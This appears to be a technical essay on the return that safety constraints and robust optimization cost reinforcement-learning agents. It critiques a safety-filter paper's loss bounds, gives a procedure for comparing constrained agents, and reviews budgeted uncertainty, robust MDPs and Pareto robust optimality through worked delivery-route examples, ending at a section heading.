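Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, tested a filter for a simulated car that can park in any of four places. The car's policy proposes a route to each. At every step, the filter looks for a collision-free path to which the policy as a whole assigns high probability. They used 50 starting positions and two obstacle layouts, one open and one with a wall blocking the side the policy initially favors. When the filter planned two seconds ahead, the car earned an average return of 366 in the layout with the wall and 360 in the open layout.

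They compare these results with an unfiltered return of 528, which they measured from the same starting positions in a car park with no obstacles. The difference of about 163 in the walled layout therefore combines the filter's effect with that of the obstacles, which would force any safe driver to take a longer route. With the obstacles present, the unfiltered policy might have earned much less than 528, since it crashes in the example episodes from both layouts. It might even have earned less than 366, in which case the gap measured with obstacles present would be negative.

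The effect of adding the filter to this policy would be the difference between its returns with and without the filter, in the same obstacle layouts and from the same starting positions. Estimating the nominal price would require training two more agents among the obstacles, one with the filter and one without it.

The comparisons between filters are sound because Jun and Joa ran all of them in the same layouts. With the wall present and a two-second horizon, three filters earned 213, 271 and 366, and none allowed a collision. They enforced the same constraints, so the spread of 153 points reflects how well each one chose among the permitted paths. The lowest-scoring filter followed only the policy's preferred route and never reached a parking place. But in the open layout it earned 382, against 360 for the new filter. The best permitted policy there must earn at least 382, so the new filter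 loses at least 22 points for reasons other than avoiding collisions.

### How much return can a filter cost?

Jun and Joa also prove an upper limit on the return lost to a filter. A tighter limit follows from the performance difference lemma, a 2002 result by Sham Kakade and John Langford, which Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use to train agents under cost limits. For a policy π and a changed policy π′ in the same decision process, it states that

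R(π′) − R(π) = (average of A(s, a)) / (1 − γ)

The **advantage** A(s, a) is the return from taking action *a* once in state *s* and then following π, minus the return from following π throughout. The average is over the states that π′ visits, with early visits counting more, and over the actions π′ takes there.

The limit follows in four steps:

1. In every state, the average advantage over π's own actions is zero, because choosing an action as π would and then following π is the same as following π.
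2. The average advantage over the actions of π′ is therefore the sum over actions of (π′(a|s) − π(a|s)) × A(s, a), where π(a|s) is the probability that π takes action *a* in state *s*.
3. Let ε be the largest advantage in absolute size. The sum is then at most ε times the sum of |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|. Half of that last sum is the total variation distance between the two policies in state *s*. If α is the largest such distance in any state, the average advantage is at most 2εα in size.
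4. Dividing by 1 − γ gives: loss of return ≤ 2εα / (1 − γ).

With ε = 1, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2. Some cases reach the formula's limit. Suppose a single state has two actions that earn 1 and 0, and π takes each half the time, so the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. Moving one percentage point of probability to the worse action loses 0.01 per step, or 1 in total when γ = 0.99, which equals the formula's limit for ε = 0.5.

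Jun and Joa use 2γεα / (1 − γ)² as the limit instead. With the same values as before, this gives 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1 / (1 − γ) = 100, so a limit of 198 excludes no possible loss. For discount factors below one half, their formula gives a smaller limit than the one derived above and can be wrong. With γ = 0.1, the two-action example loses about 0.011, but their limit is only 0.0012. Few applications discount so steeply, so in practice the bigger problem is that the limit is too loose.

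The squared term has a legitimate use in training algorithms, which have to predict a new policy's performance from the old policy's data. They average the advantage over the states the old policy visited, then correct for the new policy visiting different ones. *Constrained Policy Optimization* shows that this shift in visited states can also grow with 1 / (1 − γ), which adds the second factor. In the version in *Muesli* (2021), the correction is 4α²γε / (1 − γ)². Because α is also squared, the correction for the same values is only about 4.

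The limit is easier to use for a filter that leaves safe actions alone, because evaluators can count its interventions directly, although they still have to estimate ε. The executed action differs from the proposed one only when the filter intervenes, and each intervention changes the advantage by at most 2ε. The loss is therefore at most 2εp / (1 − γ), where *p* is the share of steps with an intervention, again with early steps counting more. If π is the best baseline policy, the formula also limits the nominal price, because the filtered version of π belongs to the restricted class. Otherwise, it limits only the loss from filtering π.

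### A deterministic filter breaks the divergence assumption

Jun and Joa measure the change in policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of π′(a|s) / π(a|s) over the actions of π′. They assume that this divergence stays below some finite number in every state. But it is infinite whenever π′ gives positive probability to an action that has none under π. Their filter outputs a single action, while a policy of the kind they use spreads its probability over a continuous range of steering angles and speeds, so any exact combination has probability zero. The assumption therefore fails, and their limit on the loss becomes infinite.

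The problem appears in their own derivation, where they model the filter's output as a bell curve and let its width shrink to zero. One term of the divergence then grows without bound. This term is the same for every path the filter might choose, so ignoring it doesn't change which path the filter selects. But the limit on lost return depends on the whole divergence, including this term.

Total variation distance can be more useful than KL divergence. If the filter passes safe proposals unchanged, the total variation distance is at most the probability of an intervention, while the KL divergence is still infinite if every unsafe proposal leads to the same fixed action, such as full braking. But if the filter always replaces a random choice from a continuous range with one definite action, the total variation distance equals 1, its maximum, and the limit of 2ε / (1 − γ) is too loose to be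 useful.

The assumption can hold when the policy chooses from a finite list of actions and gives some probability to every action the filter might substitute. It also holds if the filter redraws actions from the policy until one is safe, as long as the share of unsafe proposals stays clearly below 100% in every state. If 1% of proposals are unsafe, the divergence is about 0.01. Jun and Joa's proof converts this into an upper bound of 0.07 on the total variation distance, which is actually 0.01.

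### A procedure for comparing trained agents

1. **Use one environment.** Both agents need the same obstacles, rewards, observations and rules for ending an episode. If a crash ends the trip for one agent, it has to end it for the other.
2. **Match the training effort.** Give both agents the same number of training steps and the same amount of tuning. Oh and colleagues matched steps, network sizes and evaluation, but used the released version of Constrained Policy Optimization as it was, and an untuned method may have a larger shortfall. Extend both runs and check whether the gap changes.
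3. **Measure both kinds of restricted agent.** Train one agent inside the constraint, and separately add the constraint to the finished baseline agent. If the constraint has an adjustable budget, repeat this at several levels.
4. **Count violations.** An agent that sometimes breaks the rule is outside the restricted class and may earn more than any permitted policy. One of the filters tested by Oh and colleagues relied on a learned estimate of safety and did let some violations through.
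5. **Look for a better baseline.** Remove the constraint from the trained restricted agent, continue training, and keep the best policy found. If it beats the original baseline agent, that agent had a shortfall. In a small problem, calculate the best return exactly.
6. **Pair the episodes.** Start both agents from the same positions and expose them to the same random disturbances, so that an easy or difficult start affects both.
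7. **Repeat the training with several random seeds.** Calculate one gap for each pair of training runs, then an interval for the average gap.

Suppose five pairs of training runs produce gaps of 9, 4, 7, 2 and 8 points. The average is 6, and the usual 95% interval for five values runs from about 2.4 to 9.6. There are still only five independent measurements if each agent is tested on 100 episodes, because all the episodes of one pair share the same two trained networks. If the evaluator picks the best run for either agent, its return has to be measured on fresh episodes, because luck probably raised its return in the episodes used to pick it.

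The interval describes the measured gap, not the nominal price. If every baseline run ended with the van splitting its trips between the bridge and the ring road, while every restricted run found the main road, more seeds would only confirm a gap of −4. Training for longer or finding a better baseline could reveal the error.

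## Predict how large the price should be

An evaluator who measures a gap of −4 or 13 can't tell from that number that the nominal price is really 6, but is more likely to notice the error if they already have a rough idea of the price. Researchers in robust optimization, the part of operations research that deals with planning on uncertain data, have worked out how large the price of protection should be in simpler problems. The best-known results are in Bertsimas and Sim's *The Price of Robustness*, which shows that the price is low when many things can go wrong independently of one another. That condition holds for some agents but not for many others.

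### A budget for bad luck

Suppose four parcels have labelled weights of 30, 25, 20 and 15 kg. The labels add up to 90 kg, which is within the limit of a van that can carry 100 kg. But each parcel may weigh up to 20% more or less than its label. If all four are as heavy as possible, the load comes to 108 kg.

In 1973 Allen Soyster published a method in which the planner assumes that every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. A planner who follows it leaves one of the parcels behind. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose a budget Γ (gamma), the number of parcels that may be at their heaviest together. With Γ = 1, the planner adds the largest possible excess, 6 kg, and the load still fits at 96 kg. With Γ = 2, the planner also adds the second largest excess, 5 kg, and the load is 1 kg too heavy. The budget can also be a fraction, so with Γ = 1.5 the planner adds all of the largest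 excess and half of the second largest, and the load is 98.5 kg.

In general, the planner has to

maximize Σ cⱼxⱼ subject to Σ aⱼxⱼ + β(x, Γ) ≤ b

where xⱼ is the quantity of item *j*, cⱼ its value, aⱼ its nominal weight and *b* the capacity. The true weight can differ from aⱼ by up to âⱼ. The **protection term** β(x, Γ) is the sum of the Γ largest values of âⱼ|xⱼ|. If *n* coefficients are uncertain, Γ = 0 gives no protection and Γ = *n* gives Soyster's full protection. A problem with several constraints has a separate budget for each.

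The Γ largest excesses in the protection term depend on what the planner loads, so the planner can't identify them in advance. Bertsimas and Sim showed that the term equals the smallest value of Γz + Σ max(âⱼ|xⱼ| − z, 0) over all thresholds z ≥ 0. For the four parcels with Γ = 2, a threshold of 5 kg gives 10 + 1 = 11 kg, the same as the 6 + 5 found above. The planner can write this expression with a few extra variables and linear constraints, so a linear problem stays linear.

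In the terms used for agents, the baseline class contains every load that fits according to the labels. The restricted class contains the loads that still fit when any Γ parcels are at their heaviest. The nominal price is the value lost by choosing from the restricted class instead of the baseline class. Raising the budget Γ rules out more loads, so the price never falls as Γ grows. The shadow price of the budget gives the rate at which it rises.

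### The chance that a protected plan fails

A protected load certainly fits if at most Γ parcels are heavier than their labels. It will often fit even if more are, because some of the others will be lighter. Bertsimas and Sim put a limit on the chance that it doesn't, assuming that the weights vary independently and symmetrically around their nominal values. Let ηⱼ, between −1 and 1, be the deviation of coefficient *j* as a share of the largest possible deviation. For a whole-number budget, the argument has four steps:

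1. The plan fails only if the total deviation exceeds the protection term. Rearranging this condition gives Σ γⱼηⱼ > Γ, where each weight γⱼ lies between 0 and 1.
2. By Markov's inequality, for any θ > 0, the chance of this is at most e^(−θΓ) times the average of e^(θΣγⱼηⱼ).
3. Independence turns that average into a product of *n* averages, one for each coefficient. Symmetry keeps each of them below e^(θ²/2).
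4. The chance is therefore at most e^(−θΓ + nθ²/2). This is smallest when θ = Γ/n, which gives exp(−Γ²/2n).

They also proved a tighter bound, which is roughly the chance that *n* tosses of a fair coin produce at least Γ more heads than tails. The difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √n, so the budget needed for a given level of safety grows with √n, while the budget for full protection grows with *n*. With 200 uncertain coefficients, a budget of 33.9 keeps the chance of failure below 1%. For the same budget, the simpler exponential bound only guarantees a chance of failure below about 5.7%.

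| Uncertain coefficients | Budget for a 1% chance, exponential bound | Budget for a 1% chance, tighter bound | Tighter budget as a share of full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

### What protection cost in three experiments

**Knapsack.** The first experiment was a larger version of the van problem, with 200 items whose weights could differ from their nominal values by 10%. The best nominal load had a value of 5,592. Full protection lowered this by 5.5%, or about 308 points. The loss was below 10% because a planner drops the least valuable items first to free up space. A load that exactly fills the sack by nominal weight is too heavy about half the time. With a budget of about 37, the chance of overload was at most 0.57%, and the value fell by only 1.54%, or 86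 points. Removing the remaining risk lowered the value by another 221 points.

In the second experiment, an investor built a portfolio from 150 stocks, and those with higher expected returns were also riskier. With no protection, the best plan was to put everything into the riskiest stock. Its expected return was 1.200, or $1.20 for each dollar invested, and its lowest return in simulation was 0.911. With the budget Γ set to 15, the expected return fell to 1.172 and the lowest simulated return rose to 1.121. The investor gave up less than 3 cents per dollar on average and gained 21 cents in the worst simulated outcome. Raising Γ to 45 lowered the expected return further and hardly improved the worst outcome.

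The third experiment used PILOT4, a standard test problem for linear-programming software. Protection worsened the objective by about 7%, and a smaller budget reduced that loss only slightly because each constraint has few uncertain coefficients. As the table shows, a constraint with five of them needs full protection to bring the chance of failure below 1%, and one with ten needs most of it.

In all three experiments the loss is a true nominal price, because both plans are valued under nominal conditions. Some later studies value the two plans under different scenarios, as does the definition in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026), which studies local bodies that buy electricity for residents, compares the optimal cost at Γ = 0 with an optimal cost at budget Γ that includes an adjustment for adverse market prices.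 The adjustment first rises with the budget, then falls as the plan relies less on the market.

### Many failures with one cause

The third step of the proof assumes that the coefficients are independent, and the result changes a lot if they aren't. Suppose that 200 equally important coefficients fall into 10 groups of 20 that each move together. The planner then faces only 10 independent risks, and keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a budget of 8.2 groups, or about 163 coefficients. A planner who treats the coefficients as independent would choose a budget of 33.9, which covers fewer than two groups. If each group is equally likely to go fully up or fully down, a plan with that smaller budget that uses all the remaining room fails 38% of the time.

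The portfolio has the same weakness. The return ranges that Bertsimas and Sim assigned to the stocks imply that the investor with Γ = 15 holds about 140 of them. If a crash took every stock to the bottom of its range at once, this portfolio would return about 0.99 per dollar invested, while the safest single stock would return 1.127. An investor who fears a crash should therefore choose full protection by holding only that stock. Its expected return is 1.150, which raises the price of protection from 3 cents per dollar to 5.

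With a single common cause, partial protection does little and the square-root rule doesn't help predict the lost return. The loss depends on the best policy that still works when the cause occurs. The ban on the bridge lowers the return by only 6 points because the main road is nearly as good and stays open. If the flood that closed the bridge also blocked both other roads, only staying put would be safe, and protection would lower the return by 100 points, even though the hazard is the same.

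An attacker also undermines the probability bounds, by altering the most damaging coefficients within reach. The protection term already assumes this, so the guarantee still holds against up to Γ changes. But the planner can no longer set Γ from √n and must instead base it on how many coefficients the attacker can change. If a trick that works on one component works on all of them, the planner needs full protection.

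Estimated data cause a further problem even when nobody interferes. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) describes the optimizer's curse, in which a planner who picks the option with the best estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, so the result is, on average, worse than estimated. In sequential problems, the error lasts for the whole planning period. The deviations that matter are then no longer symmetric around the nominal values, and the chance of failure may be higher than the bounds allow.

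Bertsimas and Sim's model fits one common kind of constraint on agents. In a constrained Markov decision process, let xⱼ be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes a given action in a given state. Both the return and the expected harm are weighted sums of these numbers. If the transition probabilities are known and only the harm of each action is uncertain, the limit on expected harm has the same form as the van's weight limit. The bounds then apply as long as the errors in the harm estimates are independent and symmetric. Protecting against these errors should reduce the return only slightly if the agent visits hundreds of states about equally often. It may reduce the return much more if the agent spends most of its time in three or four states, because a few large terms then dominate the sum. If the transition probabilities are uncertain too, an error in one state changes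 how often the agent reaches other states, and the model no longer fits.

### Why the first bit of robustness is cheap

A second reason to expect low prices applies even when there is only one decision to make. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study a planner who chooses a decision *x* and receives a reward f(x, Y) that depends on something random, *Y*, such as demand. The nominal model Pₙ consists of *n* past observations, all equally likely. An adversary may replace it with another distribution *Q* but pays a penalty for moving away from the data:

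max over x of min over Q of { E_Q[f(x, Y)] + (1/δ) H(Q | Pₙ) }

Here E_Q is the average under *Q*, and H measures how far *Q* is from Pₙ. The KL divergence is one possible choice. The robustness parameter δ controls how cheaply the adversary can move, and δ = 0 stands for no protection. For small δ, the inner minimum is almost the same as the average reward minus a multiple of its variance:

mean − (δ/2) × variance

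This version assumes a common scaling of H. The robust planner is therefore giving up some average reward to make the reward less variable.

Gotoh and colleagues work out how much of each changes. If there are enough data to ignore sampling error, then for small δ

- the variance of the reward falls by about 2Kδ;
- the mean falls by about Kδ²/2.

The constant *K* depends on how strongly the decision affects the variance and how sharply the mean falls from its peak. The loss in mean divided by the reduction in variance is δ/4, so this ratio approaches zero as δ does.

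The average return is flat at its peak, but the variance usually isn't flat there. Suppose a van's average return at a speed of *x* km/h is 100 − (*x* − 60)²/100, and the variance of its return is 10*x*. The average return is highest at 60 km/h. Slowing down by 1 km/h from there lowers the average return by 0.01 points and the variance by 10. Slowing down by 10 km/h lowers the average return by 1 point and the variance by 100, which is a hundred times the loss in return for ten times the reduction in variance.

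With a finite number of observations, both formulas gain an extra term proportional to δ/n. The extra term in the mean can be positive, so a robust decision can earn more on average than one optimized on the data without robustness. Gotoh and colleagues expect any such gain to be small compared with the reduction in variance.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The reward is strictly concave and twice continuously differentiable in the decision, so it has a single smooth peak. Its moments must exist, and its average curvature and the curvature of its variance must also change smoothly.
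- H is a smooth φ-divergence, meaning that it averages a smooth convex function of the ratio between the new and old probabilities.
- The observations are independent draws from one distribution, *n* is large and δ is small.
- The planner may choose any decision, with no further constraints.

The pattern seems to hold even when some of these assumptions are violated. One of the paper's test problems involves a shop that earns money on each item until it runs out of stock or customers. For any given demand, its profit has a kink, but the assumptions require a smooth curve. Another involves an investor whose holdings have fixed limits. In both, a small δ still cut the variance a lot while lowering the mean only a little.

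The investor's results also show how easily a planner can choose too much protection. Gotoh and colleagues fitted portfolios of ten industries to 50 months of returns and tested them on three later periods of the same length. Values of δ between 2 and 5 looked reasonable on the estimated trade-off. Sizing the uncertainty set by a 90%, 95% or 99% confidence level, as is usual, gave values of 30 to 33, where the price was high. Choosing δ to maximize the estimated mean gave zero, which provides no protection.

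### Does the result carry over to policies?

This reasoning applies best to constraints that the designer can tighten gradually, such as a speed limit, a minimum distance from obstacles or a cap on motor torque. If the agent's return varies smoothly with the setting and the limit starts near the agent's preferred value, the first small tightening should reduce the return very little. A large measured drop in return after a slight tightening is then a reason to suspect poor training.

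Banning an action often has no early stage in which the agent loses very little return. Suppose the bridge is closed on one day in a hundred. The bridge route then returns 97 on average and the main road 93.66. As δ rises from zero, the agent keeps taking the bridge until δ reaches a certain level, then switches to the main road and loses all 3.34 points at once. Randomizing doesn't help, because taking the main road on a tenth of its trips loses a tenth of the 3.34 points. The average return is a straight line between the two routes, with no flat peak.

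When a neural network represents the policy, the return usually changes gradually with the network's parameters, so the argument may hold near a peak. But the return is not concave in those parameters, so there can be many peaks, and the best protected policy may be on a different one from the best unprotected policy. The theorem does not limit how much return is lost by moving from one peak to the other.

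Hazards missing from the data are a more serious problem, just as they are when a designer leaves them out of the uncertainty set. The adversary here can only change the probabilities of outcomes that the planner has observed. If the bridge was open in every observation, the route across it has zero variance, and the agent takes it for every value of δ.

Other uncertainty sets lead to other measures of robustness. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) defines the sensitivity of a decision as the rate at which its expected cost rises when the model becomes slightly wrong. For the sets in the earlier paper, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. For sets based on total variation distance, it is half the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost. By this second measure, the bridge route is much more sensitive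 than the main road once closures are among the possible outcomes. If the chance of a closure is one percentage point higher than the model assumes, the expected cost rises by 3 points on the bridge route and 0.34 on the main road.

They also suggest redesigning the system to lower the price when it is high. Their example is a shop that can return unsold stock to its supplier, which makes its profit less sensitive to wrong demand forecasts. A place to turn round before the bridge would have a similar effect for the delivery agent. All of these results concern single decisions.

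### Budgets for a sequence of decisions

Soyster's problem takes a new form when an agent acts many times. Most methods for robust Markov decision processes assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, which means that each state can have its worst conditions independently of the others. In the strictest form, as Ou and Bi explain, those conditions can also depend on the action the agent has just chosen. Rectangular sets make the calculation manageable, but they protect the agent against the worst conditions in every state at once. Without them, the calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

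Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, carried the idea of a budget over to this setting. They let conditions deviate from the nominal model at most *D* times. Suppose each step deviates independently with some small probability. Let *A* be the sum of these probabilities, *q* the acceptable chance of exceeding the budget, and L = ln(1/q). Then a budget of

D = A + (L/3) × (1 + √(1 + 18A/L))

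is large enough with probability at least 1 − q. For 100 steps with a 5% chance of deviation each and q = 1%, the formula gives 13.5, so the agent needs protection against 13 deviations instead of 100. For 1,000 steps it gives 73, or about 7% of the steps. As with the parcels, the share that needs protection falls as the number of independent risks grows. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) uses the same idea for errors in the transition probabilities. It caps the total error at √S times the largest single error, where *S* is the number of states, and justifies this by the central limit theorem.

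Mannor and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem. In the non-adaptive version, Nature decides at the start which states will deviate, and the agent never learns which ones they are. This is NP-hard, although it becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. In the adaptive version, Nature decides step by step, and the agent observes each deviation after it happens. The agent can then calculate its best policy backwards from the last step. For each state, and each number *d* of deviations still possible, it compares two values for every action:

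1. the value if conditions are nominal now and *d* deviations remain;
2. the value if conditions are at their worst now and *d* − 1 deviations remain.

It takes the lower of the two as the value of the action and chooses the action with the highest value.

Suppose the delivery agent makes several trips and the bridge will close for at most one of them. With one trip left, the main road guarantees 60 if the closure has not happened yet. If it has, the bridge is safe and returns 100. With two trips left and the closure still to come, taking the main road now gives a total of 60 + 100 = 160 if Nature closes the bridge on this trip and 94 + 60 = 154 if Nature waits, so the main road is worth 154, the lower of the two. The bridge is worth only −200 + 100 = −100, its total if Nature closes it on this trip, so the agent takes the main road.

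Over ten trips, the agent with the budget takes the main road until the closure has happened, then takes the bridge. It is guaranteed at least 906, compared with 700 for an agent that always takes the bridge. An agent with full protection takes the main road every time, even after the closure. If the closure comes on the fourth trip, the agent with the budget earns 942 and the fully protected one earns 906. If the bridge never closes, both earn 940, which is 60 less than they would have earned by always taking the bridge.

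Over 100 trips with at most one closure, always taking the bridge earns at least 9,700, while always taking the main road earns at most 9,400. A permanent ban on the bridge would lower both the nominal and the worst-case return. The loss of return predicted for a single trip can therefore be badly wrong for a long series of trips.

Mannor and colleagues tested the adaptive version on a simulated shop over 100 days. The shop normally had about ten customers a day, but on some days a rush of 20 arrived at once. A policy with a suitable budget, such as the expected number of rushes, did about as well as the best policy for a shop that knew how often rushes occur. Policies with no protection or full protection did worse. Choosing the budget is harder outside a simulation. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that there was no principled way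 to derive such sets from discrete data, and proposes one for single-stage problems.

The adaptive agent also has to know how much of the budget Nature has used. Grand-Clément points out that this departs significantly from the usual model, in which the agent sees only states and its own actions. Mannor and colleagues give two situations where it is realistic. An outside signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, may reveal the deviation, or the deviation may produce outcomes that are almost impossible under nominal conditions. A faulty sensor that keeps returning plausible readings is harder to notice than a closed bridge, so an agent that relies on such a sensor cannot safely relax after the first failure.

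Finally, the price depends on whether the agent may randomize. Suppose two actions both normally earn 1, and Nature can reduce the reward of one of them to 0 but must choose which one before the agent acts. An agent that always takes the same action is guaranteed nothing, while one that chooses by tossing a coin is guaranteed an average of 0.5. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) uses an example with these values to show that the best deterministic policy can be worse than the best randomized one by any factor. It also proves that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with two time periods and a single reward that can deviate.

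Designers may still have good reasons to forbid randomizing. Wu and colleagues mention that deterministic behaviour is easier to verify and reproduce, that pedestrians need to predict what a self-driving car will do, and that a hospital could face liability for choosing treatments at random. As with the ban on memory in the fork example, forbidding randomizing lowers only the worst-case return. The nominal price is zero because in an ordinary Markov decision process with known conditions, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

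## Trace the trade-off and price a single constraint

A nominal price applies to one restricted class of policies. An engineer who has not yet chosen a constraint needs to know how much nominal return the agent loses at each level of protection, which the **trade-off frontier** shows. A policy is on the frontier if every policy with a higher nominal return has a lower worst-case return.

In the delivery example, the frontier runs from the main road to the bridge. An agent that takes the bridge with probability *q* and otherwise takes the main road has a nominal return of 94 + 6q and a worst-case return of 60 − 260q. Each extra point of nominal return therefore lowers the worst-case return by about 43 points. The ring road and staying put are not on the frontier, because the main road has a higher nominal return than either and at least as high a worst-case return.

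### Put a weight on the worst case

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, trace the frontier by maximizing a weighted sum of the two returns:

λ R(π, P₀) + (1 − λ) W(π), with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

The weight on nominal return, λ, runs from 0, where only the worst case counts, to 1, where only the nominal model counts. The bridge scores 300λ − 200 and the main road scores 60 + 34λ, so the agent takes the bridge only if λ is above 260/266, or about 0.977.

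Every policy on the frontier maximizes the weighted sum for some λ, and every policy that maximizes it for a λ strictly between 0 and 1 is on the frontier. Xu and Mannor see no good way to pick λ in advance, so they compute the solutions for all values of λ and let the decision-maker choose from the whole curve.

This works because their agents may randomize. As Grand-Clément explains, weighted sums are sure to find the whole frontier only if the set of achievable returns is convex, meaning it contains every average of two of its points. Suppose the delivery agent may not randomize, and a shallow ford returns 97 with the bridge open and −100 with it closed. No single route beats the ford on both counts, so it is on the frontier. But no weight selects it, because a coin toss between the bridge and the main road would also average 97 and have a better worst-case return, −70. A planner who forbids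 coin tosses should instead set a floor under the worst-case return and maximize nominal return above it. With a floor of −100, this method finds the ford.

### Solve for all the weights at once

For the four original routes, let *b*, *m*, *r* and *s* be the probabilities of taking the bridge, taking the main road, taking the ring road and staying put. The planner has to

maximize λ(100b + 94m + 80r) + (1 − λ)w

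subject to

- w ≤ 100b + 94m + 80r
- w ≤ −200b + 60m + 60r
- b + m + r + s = 1, with no probability below zero

The extra variable *w* is the guaranteed return. The two inequalities keep it at or below the return in each condition, and maximizing *w* raises it to the lower of the two returns. The objective and constraints are all linear.

Longer tasks have the same form if only the rewards are uncertain. The variables are again the expected discounted counts of each action in each state, which do not depend on the rewards. Xu and Mannor assume that Nature chooses the rewards separately in each state, from a region defined by linear inequalities. Linear programming duality then lets them replace Nature's choice with a few more linear constraints.

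A linear program that has an optimal solution has one at a corner of the region its constraints define. Changing λ leaves that region as it is and changes only which corner is best. Parametric linear programming uses this to find the solutions for all weights in one pass:

1. Set λ = 0 and find the corner with the highest worst-case return. If several tie, take the one with the highest nominal return.
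2. Look for steps to a neighbouring corner that raise the nominal return, and take the one that gains the most nominal return per point of worst-case return lost.
3. Repeat the second step until no step raises the nominal return.

In the delivery example, the procedure starts at the main road, moves to the bridge and stops. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but the procedure usually works well in practice. Xu and Mannor give versions of it for tasks with a fixed number of stages, for discounted returns and for long-run averages.

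One example is a machine that wears out. At each stage, the operator either replaces it at a known cost or keeps running it and risks further wear. As the machine wears, its running cost rises and becomes more uncertain. The policy with the lowest nominal cost has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. At the other end of the frontier, the nominal cost is 18.76 and the worst-case cost is 25.68. Full protection therefore adds 1.97 to the nominal cost and takes 3.60 off the worst case, a change of about 12% in each.

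An operator who wants only some of that protection can accept part of the 1.97 increase and get at least the same share of the 3.60 reduction. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two end policies adds half of the 1.97 and removes at least half of the 3.60, and the frontier is at least as good as the coin toss.

Xu and Mannor also simulated each policy 300 times with random running costs. Policies near the nominal end had the lowest average cost, but they did worse on measures that give extra weight to high-cost runs. The nominal model was right on average in these simulations, so a cautious operator can benefit from protection even when the designer has made no error.

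### Uncertain transitions can make the past matter

The linear program no longer works if the transition probabilities are uncertain. Xu and Mannor show with a small example that the best policy for a given weight may then need memory.

A coin toss sends the agent left or right. The left branch yields 10 in normal conditions but leads to a fork in adverse ones. The right branch always leads to the same fork. There the agent can take a safe action, which yields 5, or a risky one, which yields 8 in normal conditions and 4 in adverse ones. The returns in normal and adverse conditions have equal weight, so the agent maximizes their sum.

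An agent that arrives at the fork from the right should take the risky action, since 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. An agent that arrives from the left should take the safe action. Under the nominal model it would have earned 10 without reaching the fork, so its action there affects only the worst case, where 5 is better than 4.

| Action at the fork | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
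| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Safe from the left, risky from the right | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

An agent without memory has to treat both arrivals alike. If it always takes the risky action, it loses half a point of worst-case return and gains no nominal return. It could restore the worst-case return to 4.5 by choosing the safe action half the time, but its nominal return would then fall to 8.25.

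Finding the best policy with memory is hard in general. Grand-Clément notes that even with two possible models, maximizing the plain average of the two returns is NP-hard when the transitions differ. Evaluators of large systems therefore usually have to train several policies and plot them. The best points show what is achievable, but the true frontier may be better.

### Two policies with the same guarantee can have different prices

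The main road and the ring road both guarantee 60. If the designer's software happens to return the ring road, the designer will report a loss of 20 points when a loss of 6 would have been enough.

*Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (Iancu and Trichakis, 2014) showed that ordinary robust optimization can produce wasteful solutions of this kind. A solution is **Pareto robustly optimal** if it has the best worst-case value and no other solution with that value does at least as well in every condition and better in at least one. The ring road fails this test because the main road matches it when the bridge is closed and beats it by 14 points when the bridge is open.

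The cure is the second optimization that a fair robust comparator also needs:

1. Find the best worst-case return in the restricted class, W* = max over Π′ of W(π).
2. Among the policies in Π′ with W(π) ≥ W*, choose the one with the highest nominal return R(π, P₀).

For the delivery agent, the first step gives a worst-case return of 60, and the second selects the main road. Iancu and Trichakis work with linear problems, for which the second step is no harder than the first. An evaluator who can only estimate worst-case returns should allow a small tolerance in the second step, or random error will exclude good policies.

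Choosing a policy only for its worst-case return can forgo a lot of return relative to the amount guaranteed. In one of Grand-Clément's examples with two possible models, every policy with the best worst-case return has a return of exactly 1 in the first model, but the returns of these policies in the second model range from 1 to 2.

The second step always finds the smallest loss of return that the guarantee requires, but it may waste some return in other scenarios. *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (2019) restates when it wastes none. The problem must be linear, and the planner must run the second optimization for a scenario in the interior of the uncertainty set. Such a scenario is an average that gives some weight to every other scenario, so an improvement in any of them also raises the return in the interior scenario.

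A nominal model in the middle of a margin of error meets this condition, but "bridge open" does not, because it is at one end of the set. Suppose the set also included fog, and a riverside road had the same returns as the main road except in fog, where it returned 85 and the main road returned 70. The two steps would leave the roads tied. Maximizing the average return over all conditions, with the first two results held fixed, would select the riverside road.

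Agents that react to what they observe need one more precaution. Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2022) give an example from radiotherapy in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*. Two parts of a tumour each need a total dose between 50 and 60, and doctors learn the exact needs only halfway through treatment. Each of the two stages must deliver between 20 and 40 to both parts. Healthy tissue absorbs a fixed share of the total, so a lower total is better.

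Any first dose from 20 to 40 allows a plan whose total never exceeds 60. If the doctors also fix the second dose in advance, the total is always 60 and these plans look equally good, but they differ once the second dose can respond to the measurements. If both parts turn out to need only 50, a first dose of 25 allows a total of 50, but a first dose of 35 forces a total of 55 because the second stage has to add at least 20. First doses above 30 are therefore wasteful. As with the chemical plants, we can compare early decisions fairly only if the later ones can adapt.

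### A shadow price is the slope of a trade-off curve

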